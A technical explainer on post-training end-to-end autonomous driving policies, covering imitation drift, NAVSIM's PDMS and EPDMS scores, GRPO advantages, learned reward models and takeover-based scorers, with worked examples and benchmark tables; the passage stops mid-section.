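# Learned proxy rewards and closed-loop feedback in training driving policies

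## How a driving policy is trained and where its feedback comes from

A driving policy is a model that turns a vehicle's sensor input into a path for it to follow. Older automated vehicles chained separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning a way around them. An end-to-end policy does all of this in one trainable system, from camera images to path. Most end-to-end policies start by imitating human drivers. Imitation alone leaves them fragile, so developers add a further round of training, called post-training, which requires some measure of how good a path is.

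That measure can come from two places. A program can grade a proposed path without a car driving it. This needs few resources and works at every moment of every recording, but the program has to guess what would have happened next. Alternatively, a car, nearly always a simulated one, can drive the path, and training can use what actually happened. This needs far more resources, and the most informative events, such as a near miss with a pedestrian, are rare. There is a fair amount of recent evidence on how well the program's grade can substitute for the driven result, and on whether it fails mainly around pedestrians and obstacles, but both questions remain open.

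### From sensor input to a moving car

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical policy. It takes image sequences from several cameras and merges them into a view from above, from which it extracts lane lines, road edges, traffic signals and the other road users with their likely motion. It also receives the car's own state and a navigation instruction. It outputs two sets of probabilities, one over sideways and one over forward movements for the next half-second. Most policies look further ahead and produce a plan (also called a trajectory), a sequence of future positions covering perhaps two to six seconds. Some choose from a fixed set of trajectories. For example, one of the policies post-trained in *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assigns a probability to each of 512 ready-made trajectories.

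A controller compares the car's position and speed with the policy's plan and computes steering, throttle and brake. A moment later, the policy issues a new plan from wherever the car is by then. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances squared tracking error against the size of the corrections. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the control step as a separate source of error that any score computed on the plan alone leaves out.

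### Imitation, and why it drifts

Behaviour cloning trains a driving policy to imitate recorded human driving. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces its use in driving back to ALVINN, an early neural network that steered from camera images. Each training example pairs a state $s_t$ from the human log with the action $a_t$ that the driver took there. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce the squared distance $\| a_t - \pi(s_t) \|^2$, averaged over the states that the human reached. This is open-loop training because the next frame always comes from the recording, whatever action the policy proposes.

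A network trained to imitate human driving can match the human path for the wrong reasons. Gao and colleagues point to policies that merely extend the car's past motion into the future. This fits ordinary driving well, which makes up most of a log.

The other problem appears once the policy drives. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side, and a policy might put it 5 cm too far to the right every half-second. On a recorded drive, every frame starts from the human driver's position, so the error is 5 cm each time and the average looks excellent. When the policy drives, the errors add up, and the car is 30 cm off centre after three seconds and touches the line after eight. It may well do worse, because the human log has very few views from 30 cm off centre with the car pointing towards the kerb, so the network has had few examples of steering back. Researchers use the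 terms distribution shift and covariate shift for this gap between the states in training and the states a policy reaches by its own driving.

Lin and colleagues checked that simulated images were not the cause of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop error. They rebuilt scenes from nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, and found that three imitation-trained policies had nearly the same open-loop errors on the real and rendered images. When one of the three, UniAD, drove the simulated car itself, its error grew far beyond the open-loop figure as the prediction horizon lengthened. Over 70 scenes, UniAD completed 39.4% of the route on average.

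Training a policy on recorded frames shifted sideways, with the human's path kept as the target, teaches it some recovery, but *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* calls this only a partial solution. Another solution is DAgger, in which an expert labels the unfamiliar states the policy gets into. DAgger has a proven bound on how errors accumulate, but *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that it is limited in practice by the need for someone to do the labelling.

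### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning drops the target path. The policy acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training raises the expected total of rewards over the drive. In driving the rewards are largely penalties, for hitting something or for leaving the road. Later rewards count for less. Chen and colleagues multiply by 0.98 for each further step, so a collision fifty steps away weighs a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The rule for changing the policy is the policy gradient:

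$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ A(s,\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s) \big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks plan $\tau$ in state $s$. $J(\theta)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states the policy visits when it drives, with later states weighted less because of the discount, and over the plans it picks there. The advantage $A(s,\tau)$ is how much better plan $\tau$ turns out than the policy's average choice in the same state. Training makes plans more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

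Suppose a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The policy keeps its speed with probability 0.9, which has an expected total reward of −4, and brakes with probability 0.1, which has an expected total reward of −1. The average in this state is −3.7, so keeping speed has an advantage of −0.3 and braking has an advantage of +2.7. The advantage for braking gives a strong training signal, but the signal is sparse because the policy brakes on only one in ten visits to this state and seldom visits such states at all.

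The formula averages over the states the policy itself visits, whereas imitation averages over the human driver's states. The advantage has to be estimated, because it compares plans and a car can execute only one plan from any given moment. Gao and colleagues train an extra output of the network, a value function, to predict the total reward from each state, and they spread the penalty for a crash back over the actions that led up to it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no value function. It scores several candidate plans from one state and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's mean. For a driving policy, this usually means scoring plans the car never drove, which again requires a guess about the future.

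Researchers in this area all still use imitation learning. Gao and colleagues train the policy by imitation first, because reinforcement learning from scratch is unstable. They continue to mix in human demonstrations during reinforcement learning, because trial and error alone tends to produce jerky driving unlike a human's.

### Three questions about any training signal

The many methods for training driving policies are easier to compare by their feedback signals than by their names. The signals differ in whether their states come from a human log or the policy's own driving, whether the future after the plan is estimated or executed, and whether that future is scored by a rule, a learned model or a person.

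| Signal | States | Future | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS, the plan score of the NAVSIM benchmark | human log | estimated | rule |
| Learned reward model, in its usual form | human log | estimated | learned model |
| Counterfactual score in CRAFT, by Chen and colleagues | visited by the policy | estimated | rule |
| Reinforcement learning in a reconstructed scene, as Gao and colleagues run it | visited by the policy | executed in simulation | rule |
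| A human driver's takeover | visited by the policy | executed on a road | person |

PDMS grades a four-second plan against recorded traffic, while a learned reward model is a network that predicts how good a plan is. CRAFT's counterfactual score differs from PDMS mainly in the first column. It removes the mismatch of states but still relies on a guess about the future, so neither "open loop" nor "closed loop" describes it accurately. The takeover row also involves a guess, because a driver who grabs the wheel cuts the policy's plan short. The danger was real enough for the driver to act, but the driver could only estimate whether a collision would have followed.

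In the NVIDIA survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, Chitta, Packer and colleagues classify closed-loop training similarly, by how the actions are generated, how the environment's response is generated, and whether the objective is imitation, reinforcement or both. Classifying methods by what scores the plan, instead of by the objective, separates a hand-written collision test from a neural network's score of the same plan. Both can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, but they fail in different ways.

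One training run can also combine several rows. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, mixes frames from human logs, log frames with the car's pose shifted, and the policy's own driving in rebuilt scenes. For part of that driving, a teacher supplies a path to copy. The rest has no target path and uses only a penalty measured against road edges, other road users and, in one round, lanes.

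### Where the driving takes place

In this literature, "closed loop" and "grounded" usually mean executed in a simulator. Chen and colleagues, for example, use "real closed-loop world" to refer to the simulator CARLA. Researchers use simulators because closed-loop training on real roads carries safety risks and costs that Gao and colleagues call prohibitive. Other traffic does not necessarily respond to the car in a closed-loop simulation. In many simulators it repeats its recorded motion whatever the policy does, which is called log replay.

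CARLA uses a game engine to render its streets, cars and pedestrians, and on the benchmarks discussed here its traffic reacts. The paper that introduced it, *CARLA* (2017), argues for simulation because even one robotic car takes significant funds and manpower, and one car will never encounter enough rare cases. Its example of a rare case is a pedestrian who strays onto the road while another car approaches from behind and may hit a vehicle that brakes too hard. However, Gao and colleagues judge game-engine images too unrealistic for training policies that must work from real cameras.

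Gaussian splatting fits a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs to the images of a recorded drive until the cloud reproduces them, and can then render the scene from positions where the camera never was. The rendered images look like the real street near the recorded path but degrade further away. Lin and colleagues therefore discard drives that stray past a set distance, and Gao and colleagues end an episode at the first collision or large deviation because the images afterwards are too noisy to learn from. Most traffic in these scenes is replayed from logs and doesn't react to the policy's driving, so a replayed pedestrian will walk straight through a car that stops in the way.

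Some simulators have no images, only a map and the positions, speeds and outlines of road users. They are fast and suit planners that receive perfect knowledge of their surroundings. They cannot test the part of an end-to-end policy that detects pedestrians in images, which is why *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) holds that simulators such as CARLA are essential for testing these policies rigorously. Simulation without images is still useful for estimating possible futures. CRAFT, for example, computes its counterfactual score from a two-second simulation that represents road users as rectangles.

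### Bench2Drive and its two scores

The most common yardstick for closed-loop results in this field is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA that covers 44 types of scenario, such as a car cutting in or a detour around an obstacle. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one safety-critical scenario. The benchmark has two main metrics, Driving Score (DS) and Success Rate (SR):

$$DS = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij}, \qquad SR = \frac{n_{\text{success}}}{n}$$

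Here $n$ is the number of routes, $n_{\text{success}}$ the number finished without any infraction, $RC_i$ the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, $m_i$ the number of infractions on route $i$, and $p_{ij}$ the penalty factor for infraction $j$. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that finishes with a stop sign violation as its only infraction scores 80, but its route still counts as a failure in the Success Rate.

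Because the score is a product, a policy can gain by stopping early. A car that stops for good after completing 60% of a route without infractions scores 60, while a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50. CARLA has since switched its leaderboard to a linear formula to close this loophole, but Bench2Drive results still use the product.

Comparisons of driving scores can also mislead because the protocols in use treat slow driving differently. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists a penalty that multiplies the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly. Two such penalties multiply it by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting one pedestrian does. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as leaving speed out of the Driving Score and reporting it as a separate Efficiency figure, the car's speed relative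 to surrounding traffic at 20 checkpoints along the route. Wang and colleagues give Hydra-NeXt's score as 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, a gap larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

The benchmark is also narrower than one might expect from its 220 routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a Driving Score of 86.97 for its own model, but warns that the short routes require little long-range planning and that the models were already trained in the test towns. Bench2Drive reports the Success Rate separately for five skills (merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs), but none of them isolates pedestrians. Hitting one pedestrian on an otherwise perfect route lowers the overall Driving Score by only 50/220,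 or 0.23 points.

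## Scoring a plan against recorded traffic

Wang and colleagues note that testing one policy in CARLA takes hours, and reinforcement learning needs far more driving than a test does. NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real drives, scores a policy without having it drive. The policy sees one moment of a recording and proposes a four-second plan. A program then works out what would have happened if the car had followed the plan while everyone else moved exactly as in the recording. It scores the result from 0 to 1, and this number is called the PDM Score, or PDMS. Researchers introduced the score to compare policies, and several groups now also train on it.

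### Four seconds of replay

*NAVSIM* (2024) takes its scenes from OpenScene, a slimmed-down release of the nuPlan dataset with 120 hours of driving at two frames per second. For each scene, the policy receives images from eight cameras, a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. It plans once, and the program then advances in steps of a tenth of a second. A linear-quadratic regulator tracks the plan, and a kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel, computes where the car ends up. The program represents other road users only as outlines on a map, so it has no images to render.

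Replay can make a plan seem more dangerous or safer than it is. If a pedestrian crossed because the human driver stopped, the recorded pedestrian still crosses when the plan keeps going. The program then counts a collision that a real pedestrian might have avoided by waiting. If a plan slows down near the kerb, a real pedestrian might step out, but the recorded one stays on the pavement.

### How PDMS adds up

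The score combines five checks:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, for example those that happen while the car is standing still.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
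- **TTC** (time to collision) is 1 unless, at some step, the car would collide within a set time by holding its speed and heading. Then it is 0.
- **C** (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed finds it could safely cover. It is capped at 1.

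NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a plan that hits a pedestrian scores 0 no matter how good the rest of it is. Failing the TTC check lowers the score by 5/12, or 0.42, the same as making no progress. A car that stands still for four seconds without breaking a rule therefore gets 0.58. The benchmark averages over scenes, and papers usually quote the average multiplied by 100.

Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. On the full dataset, a car that simply holds its speed and heading scores 79, against 91 for the human drivers. *NAVSIM* therefore drops every scene in which this simple plan scores above 80. It also drops scenes in which the human scores below 80, mainly to remove labelling errors. This leaves 103,000 training samples (navtrain) and 12,000 test samples (navtest). On navtest, the simple plan scores 20.6 and the humans score 94.8.

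As a side effect, the second filter removes every scene in which the recorded driver had a near miss, as defined by the TTC check, because a human driver who fails that check can score at most 0.58. The policy therefore trains only on scenes in which the human driver passed the check, although it can still propose dangerous plans in them.

### Three plans behind a stopped van

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead. The policy proposes three plans, all of which are comfortable, hit nothing and stay within the drivable area. The first waits behind the van and achieves 0.4 of the possible progress, the second passes the van with plenty of room, and the third passes but fails the TTC check on the way. The scores are:

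$$\frac{5 + 2 + 5(0.4)}{12} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{5 + 2 + 5}{12} = 1.0, \qquad \frac{0 + 2 + 5}{12} \approx 0.58$$

Waiting scores decently but clearly worse than a good pass. This ranking depends on PDMS having no term for driving in the oncoming lane, which passing the van may require.

### EPDMS and the human driver's violations

NAVSIM's second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced, uses an extended score:

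$$\text{EPDMS} = f_{NC}\, f_{DAC}\, f_{DDC}\, f_{TLC} \times \frac{5 f_{EP} + 5 f_{TTC} + 2 f_{LK} + 2 f_{HC} + 2 f_{EC}}{16}$$

The new multiplying terms are driving direction compliance (DDC), which can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and traffic light compliance (TLC), which is 0 or 1. The average now includes lane keeping (LK), and history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) replace its single comfort term. The filter $f$ sets a term to 1 if the human driver broke that term's rule in the same scene, and otherwise keeps the plan's own result.

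Cao and colleagues give the example of a driver who briefly enters the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. In the van scene, suppose that passing earns half marks for driving direction and fails lane keeping. If the human driver also passed and broke both rules, the filter cancels both penalties and the roomy pass scores 1.0, ahead of waiting at 0.81. If the human waited, the same pass scores 0.5 × 14/16, or 0.44, well below waiting. The score for passing therefore depends on what the human driver did, even though the van, the road and the plan are the same in both cases.

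The filter can also hide real danger. If the recorded driver squeezed past a cyclist and failed the TTC check, a plan that passes even closer still gets full credit on that term. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may overlook important failures because human driving is not always a gold standard.

The second version also changes the replay so that other vehicles respond to the car through the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following the vehicle in front. Pedestrians still follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

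The benchmark also tests each policy in two stages. The first uses the real recording. The second tests whether the policy copes with being slightly off the human's path, using images rendered in advance by Gaussian splatting from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later. The benchmark gives most weight to the rendered positions nearest the end of the policy's first plan, and multiplies the two stages' scores. For Latent TransFuser, a camera-only policy, the shift in position lowered the score far more than the rendering did. Replacing the real first-stage images with rendered ones lowered its EPDMS from 62.3 to 61.0, and moving to the second-stage positions lowered it to 44.2.

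Many papers report EPDMS on navtest using only the first stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. Their leaderboard uses navhard, a separate and harder set of scenes, where the best score in March 2026 was 56.6. A navtest score in the eighties is not comparable with navhard scores.

### From scores to probabilities

GRPO turns such scores into advantages. For a group of $G$ plans from the same scene with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of plan $i$ is

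$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. With PDMS, the three van plans have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

To see what the update does, suppose that the policy holds one raw number per plan. It exponentiates each number and divides by the sum to get probabilities. One step of training that raises $\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \hat{A}_i \log \pi(\tau_i)$ adds $\eta \hat{A}_i / 3$ to each raw number, where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from equal probabilities, and with an unrealistically large step size of 2 to make the shift visible, the result is:

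| Plan | PDMS | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.75 | −0.16 | 33% | 24% |
| Pass with room | 1.00 | +1.30 | 33% | 63% |
| Pass too close | 0.58 | −1.14 | 33% | 13% |

After five such steps with the same three plans, the policy passes with room 99% of the time. It almost never waits, even though waiting is safe, because the group contained a better plan.

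Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of a difference hardly matter. Three safe plans that score 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so a trivial difference in progress produces about as strong a signal as the near miss with the van. If all scores are equal, there is no signal, and Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

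### When every plan in the group is bad

Since advantages are relative, a terrible plan can have a positive one. Suppose two plans hit a pedestrian and score 0, while the third swerves into a static object and keeps some fraction of its score. The advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, whatever that fraction is. The plan that hits the object is reinforced more strongly than the one that passed the van with room. If all three plans hit the object and differ only in progress, the update favours the one that got furthest.

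PDMS itself limits the problem, because a group in which every plan hits a road user scores 0 throughout and produces no update. The problem is also less likely to arise when the group is varied enough to contain a safe plan. But *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps its groups narrow for a reason. Its policy generates plans around anchors, which are typical trajectories that each represent an intention, such as turning right or going straight. Comparing a right turn with going straight would push the policy towards whichever is more common, so the method compares plans only within one anchor. If the anchor for overtaking leads into oncoming traffic, every plan in its group may collide, and the best of them could still get a positive advantage.

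Their fix is to replace the advantage with

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{trunc}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the plan collides} \\ \max(0, \hat{A}_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a shortened training run, adding this rule raised the no-collision figure from 97.7 to 98.1 and the TTC figure from 93.6 to 94.5, while progress stayed at 85.7. However, the close pass in the van scene doesn't collide, so the rule changes its advantage from −1.14 to 0. Training still favours the better plan but no longer directly penalises the close pass.

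### Policies trained on the score

In *ReCogDrive*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use PDMS as the reward. Their policy combines a vision-language model with a diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a plan through a series of small corrections. Each correction is drawn at random from a known normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. The update multiplies the log-probability of each correction by the advantage of the finished plan, with less weight on the early, noisy corrections. They first train the planner to imitate human drivers, then use GRPO for ten passes over the training data.

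Zou and colleagues start from DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner trained by imitation. Their main text writes the reward as a function of the finished plan without spelling it out, so training and test scores probably overlap but may not be identical. For Li and colleagues the overlap is complete: they train on PDMS in one set of recordings and report PDMS on another. These are the navtest results of both groups:

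| Policy | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, imitation only | 98.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 100 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| Li and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| DiffusionDrive, imitation only | 98.2 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 100 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| Zou and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 98.3 | 97.9 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

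The gains of 2.8 and 3.1 points are probably real, since *NAVSIM* found a standard deviation of only 0.56 points between three training runs of the same policy with different random seeds. The 3.1-point gain may not come entirely from reinforcement learning, because Zou and colleagues also trained a new module that selects the final plan. But the plans also scored higher before selection. With reinforcement learning, the PDMS of the top ten of 20 generated plans per scene rose from 75.3 to 84.4, though the plans became less varied.

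The gains came from policies learning to stay within the drivable area and make more progress, while collisions barely changed in either case. One explanation is that collisions were already rare, so few groups contained both colliding and collision-free plans to compare. Progress had more room to improve because EP measures the car against PDM-Closed, and even human drivers average only 87.5. *NAVSIM* notes that imitation alone cannot reach the maximum score on this term. Training on PDMS therefore encourages a policy to drive less like a human and more like a rule-based planner.

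Both groups keep an imitation term in the training objective alongside the score, and Li and colleagues found that training collapsed when they weighted that term too lightly. With a weight of 0.01, the policy reached a PDMS of 89.6, but with 0.001, PDMS fell to 85.9, below where it had started.

Li and colleagues also report an EPDMS of 83.6 on navtest with the first stage alone, and Zou and colleagues report 85.5. The 83.6 is hard to interpret because it may belong to a different version of the model. The drivable-area result beside it is 95.2, close to the 95.1 from before reinforcement learning and well below the 97.8 from after it.

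Other work uses different policies or objectives. *WorldRFT* (2025) applies reinforcement fine-tuning to a planner with a latent world model, a compact learned prediction of how the scene will develop. The paper argues that earlier latent world models learn to reconstruct scenes, which is poorly suited to planning. DriveDPO is named after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs instead of group scores. Wang and colleagues list its closed-loop results on Bench2Drive as a Driving Score of 62.02 and a Success Rate of 30.62%.

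### Ways to score well without driving well

A policy exploits a score when it raises the number without driving better, and PDMS allows this in several ways. It has no term for traffic lights or stop signs, so running a red light doesn't lower the score unless the recording contains someone for the car to hit. It also doesn't count rear-end collisions into the car as the car's fault, even when the car brakes sharply in front of a close follower. *NAVSIM* acknowledges both gaps. EPDMS closes the gap for traffic lights, but it still treats rear-end collisions leniently and adds the human filter.

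Testing a policy on its training score can't reveal whether it exploits these gaps, because the test has the same gaps. Terms added to the score later are more informative. PDM-Closed picks its plans with the original scoring function, and on navhard it had the highest EPDMS in March 2026 even though it passed the new extended comfort check in only 36.0% of first-stage scenes. Latent TransFuser, which learned by imitation, passed in 79.1% but had an EPDMS of only 25.1. Cao and colleagues describe poor comfort as a weakness of PDM-Closed that earlier benchmarks had overlooked. Extended comfort makes up only 2/16 of the average, so a planner can neglect it and still get the highest score. These results are weak evidence of exploitation, because PDM-Closed also has perfect knowledge of its surroundings, which may explain its lead.

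Excessive caution is another easy way to score well, since a policy that stands still still gets a PDMS of 0.58. Of the eight policies that Wang and colleagues compare, SafeDrive has the best collision, drivable-area and TTC figures and ranks third on PDMS. It ranks fifth on Bench2Drive's Driving Score, which they attribute to overly conservative driving.

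## Scores produced by learned models

Computing PDMS requires a map and the positions of all other road users over the next four seconds. A recording contains both, but the future positions are unavailable to a car on the road. A learned reward model, or learned scorer, instead scores a plan from current sensor data. A car can use it to compare plans while driving, and developers can use it as a fast source of reward during training. It can also learn preferences that nobody has written as rules, for example from the moments when human drivers took the wheel. However, the network adds its own errors to those already in its training labels.

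These networks vary considerably in design. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a planner to predict rule-based scores for a fixed set of plans. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) used predicted scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues, who measured how far UniAD drifts in simulation, also trained a network to predict the total reward over several future steps. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on takeovers by human drivers.

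| Scorer | Inputs | Training labels | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | sensor data, fixed set of plans | rule-based scores, human path | scores for each plan on several metrics | choosing a plan while driving |
| IRL-VLA | camera images, one plan | EPDMS terms computed by NAVSIM | eight terms and their weighted sum | reward in reinforcement learning |
| Lin and colleagues | camera images, car's state, one plan | rewards from simulated drives | expected total reward, in four parts | choosing a plan while driving |
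| Ren and colleagues | camera and laser features, a set of plans | human driving and takeovers on roads | one score per plan | choosing new training targets |

### Predicting the rule-based score

A recorded drive contains one human path per scene, so a planner trained by imitation learns nothing about the alternatives. Rules can score any number of these alternatives. Hydra-MDP learns from both the human path and the rule-based scores of a fixed set of plans, with separate outputs for different metrics. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) describes the rule-based metrics as teachers that broaden what the planner learns. Once trained, the planner no longer needs the map or the recorded future. Hydra-MDP won the NAVSIM challenge.

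*Drive-JEPA* (2026) computes the rule-based EPDMS in advance for 8,192 plans in every training scene, which would come to about 840 million scores on navtrain's 103,000 samples. It then uses the best-scoring plans as extra targets to imitate. Without these targets, the policy's proposals for a scene were all nearly the same.

A network that predicts a rule-based score also omits whatever the rule omits. PDMS, for example, leaves out extended comfort, which compares plans made at successive moments. In the first-stage navhard results that Jiang and colleagues list, Hydra-MDP passes this check in 58.7% of scenes and GTRS-Aug, another planner that relies on learned scores, in 54.2%, compared with 79.1% for the imitation-trained Latent TransFuser. A planner that chooses again from a fixed set of plans at every moment can jump from one plan to another, and a score computed on single plans doesn't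 penalise that.

Some of the same researchers later wrote in *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that planners trained open loop struggle to react quickly to other road users and may propose plans that a car can't physically follow. Their new planner therefore also predicts control commands directly.

### A learned reward in place of the simulator

IRL-VLA's scorer, which Jiang and colleagues call a reward world model, converts the camera images into a bird's-eye view and takes the features at each point along the plan. A separate small network then predicts each EPDMS term except extended comfort, which the scorer omits because computing the labels would take two simulations per scene.

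A scorer trained only on good plans would learn little about bad ones, so Jiang and colleagues train theirs on half-finished plans from every step of their diffusion planner, typical human paths from clusterings of different sizes, and plans that start from shifted positions. NAVSIM computes the labels for all of them. The method is named after inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means inferring a reward from observed behaviour, but it is closer to ordinary supervised learning of a known score. The reinforcement learning stage no longer needs the simulator, but the labels still depend on the simulator's assumptions.

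The policy then trains with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. An imitation term keeps it close to human driving. These are the results on navhard's first stage:

| Policy | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 83.9 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| With the learned reward | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 72.4 | 74.9 |

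The policy makes much more progress but is less safe on all three safety measures. The points lost to at-fault collisions nearly double, from 1.7 to 3.1. The total score rises by only 0.5, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.56 that *NAVSIM* found between training runs on the older PDMS. The gain also depends on the weight of the imitation term. A weight of 0.5 gave the 74.9 in the table, while weights of 1.0 and 0.1 gave 73.9 and 73.4, both below the score before reinforcement learning.

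One possible cause is the way the predicted terms combine. Jiang and colleagues give the reward as

$$\hat{r} = \sum_m w_m \hat{r}_m$$

where $\hat{r}_m$ is the predicted value of term $m$ and $w_m$ its weight. In EPDMS itself, the collision and drivable-area terms multiply the rest. In a sum, a plan that hits a pedestrian loses only the weight of the collision term and can win some of it back through progress. Jiang and colleagues write that the weights follow EPDMS, but EPDMS defines no weights for the terms that multiply. If their code follows the printed formula, the policy may simply have learned the trade-off that the reward offered.

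### Predicting the outcome of several steps

The labels that Lin and colleagues use come from executed driving in simulation. They take a plan from an existing policy such as UniAD, rotate it, warp it or add noise, and let the simulated car follow it through a rebuilt nuScenes scene. They repeat this at the next step, keeping only the branches with the highest reward so far. A network then learns to predict the discounted total of rewards over the next $T$ steps, called a Q-value, from the camera images, the car's state and the plan:

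$$Q = w_{\text{route}} Q_{\text{route}} + w_{\text{dist}} Q_{\text{dist}} + w_{\text{collision}} Q_{\text{collision}} + w_{\text{speed}} Q_{\text{speed}}$$

The four parts cover following the route, staying close to the lane, avoiding collisions and keeping to a suitable speed. Each part is a separately trained network.

While the car is driving, a second network called an adapter proposes 20 corrections to the plan from the original policy, which stays frozen. The car follows the version with the highest Q-value. In Boston scenes that were not in the training data, this raised UniAD's route completion from 39.3% to 93.7%. It also raised the HUGSIM driving score, which multiplies route completion by a PDMS-like average, from 22.2 to 60.9. Selection by Q-value without the adapter also reached 60.9, so the scorer accounts for nearly all of the gain in these scenes.

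With only the route part of the score removed, the car completed just 6.9% of the route. Removing only the collision part hardly changed the driving score in the ordinary Boston scenes, at 60.8. The effect was much larger in ten scenes with a hostile road user, where a version without the collision part completed 57.7% of the route, compared with 95.1% for the full system. Some of that difference comes from the adapter, which the reduced version also lacked.

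Filtering the training data may also limit what the Q-value network learns about danger. A simulated drive ends when it strays too far from the recorded path or when its reward falls below a minimum, and the step that falls below the minimum doesn't enter the dataset. Depending on the minimum, the dataset may contain few serious crashes.

### Learning from takeovers

Ren and colleagues work with a policy that already runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai under human supervision. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 six-second plans and follows the one it ranks highest. Whenever a driver takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after. After filtering, 11,162 takeover segments remained, containing about four million frames. In the raw logs, most takeovers involved navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) or avoiding obstacles (22.3%).

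Ren and colleagues train a scorer to find a better path for the seconds before the takeover. Imitating what the drivers did would be the simplest use of these segments, but drivers often react late, and some take over when the car's plan was fine.

They first create earlier versions of each correction, shifted forward by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If $p_t(s)$ is the recorded position $s$ seconds after time $t$, the version shifted by $\Delta$ is

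$$\tau_\Delta(s) = p_t(s + \Delta) - p_t(\Delta)$$

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s. The driver takes over after 2 seconds, and after 4 seconds and 40 m the car is 1.5 m further left. If the same manoeuvre started 1.5 seconds earlier, the car would be 1.5 m further left after 2.5 seconds and 25 m.

A shifted path can be worse than the original. Turning earlier may cut across a kerb, and in two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths leave the drivable area. The scorer therefore also evaluates the policy's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or squeezed copies of each. Including the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, there are 134 candidates. If a shifted path starts at a speed or heading too different from the car's current one, a random variation of the recorded path replaces it.

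### The two losses

The scorer gives each candidate $i$ a number $s_i$. The first loss is a cross-entropy, which teaches it to prefer the candidate closest to the path the car actually took:

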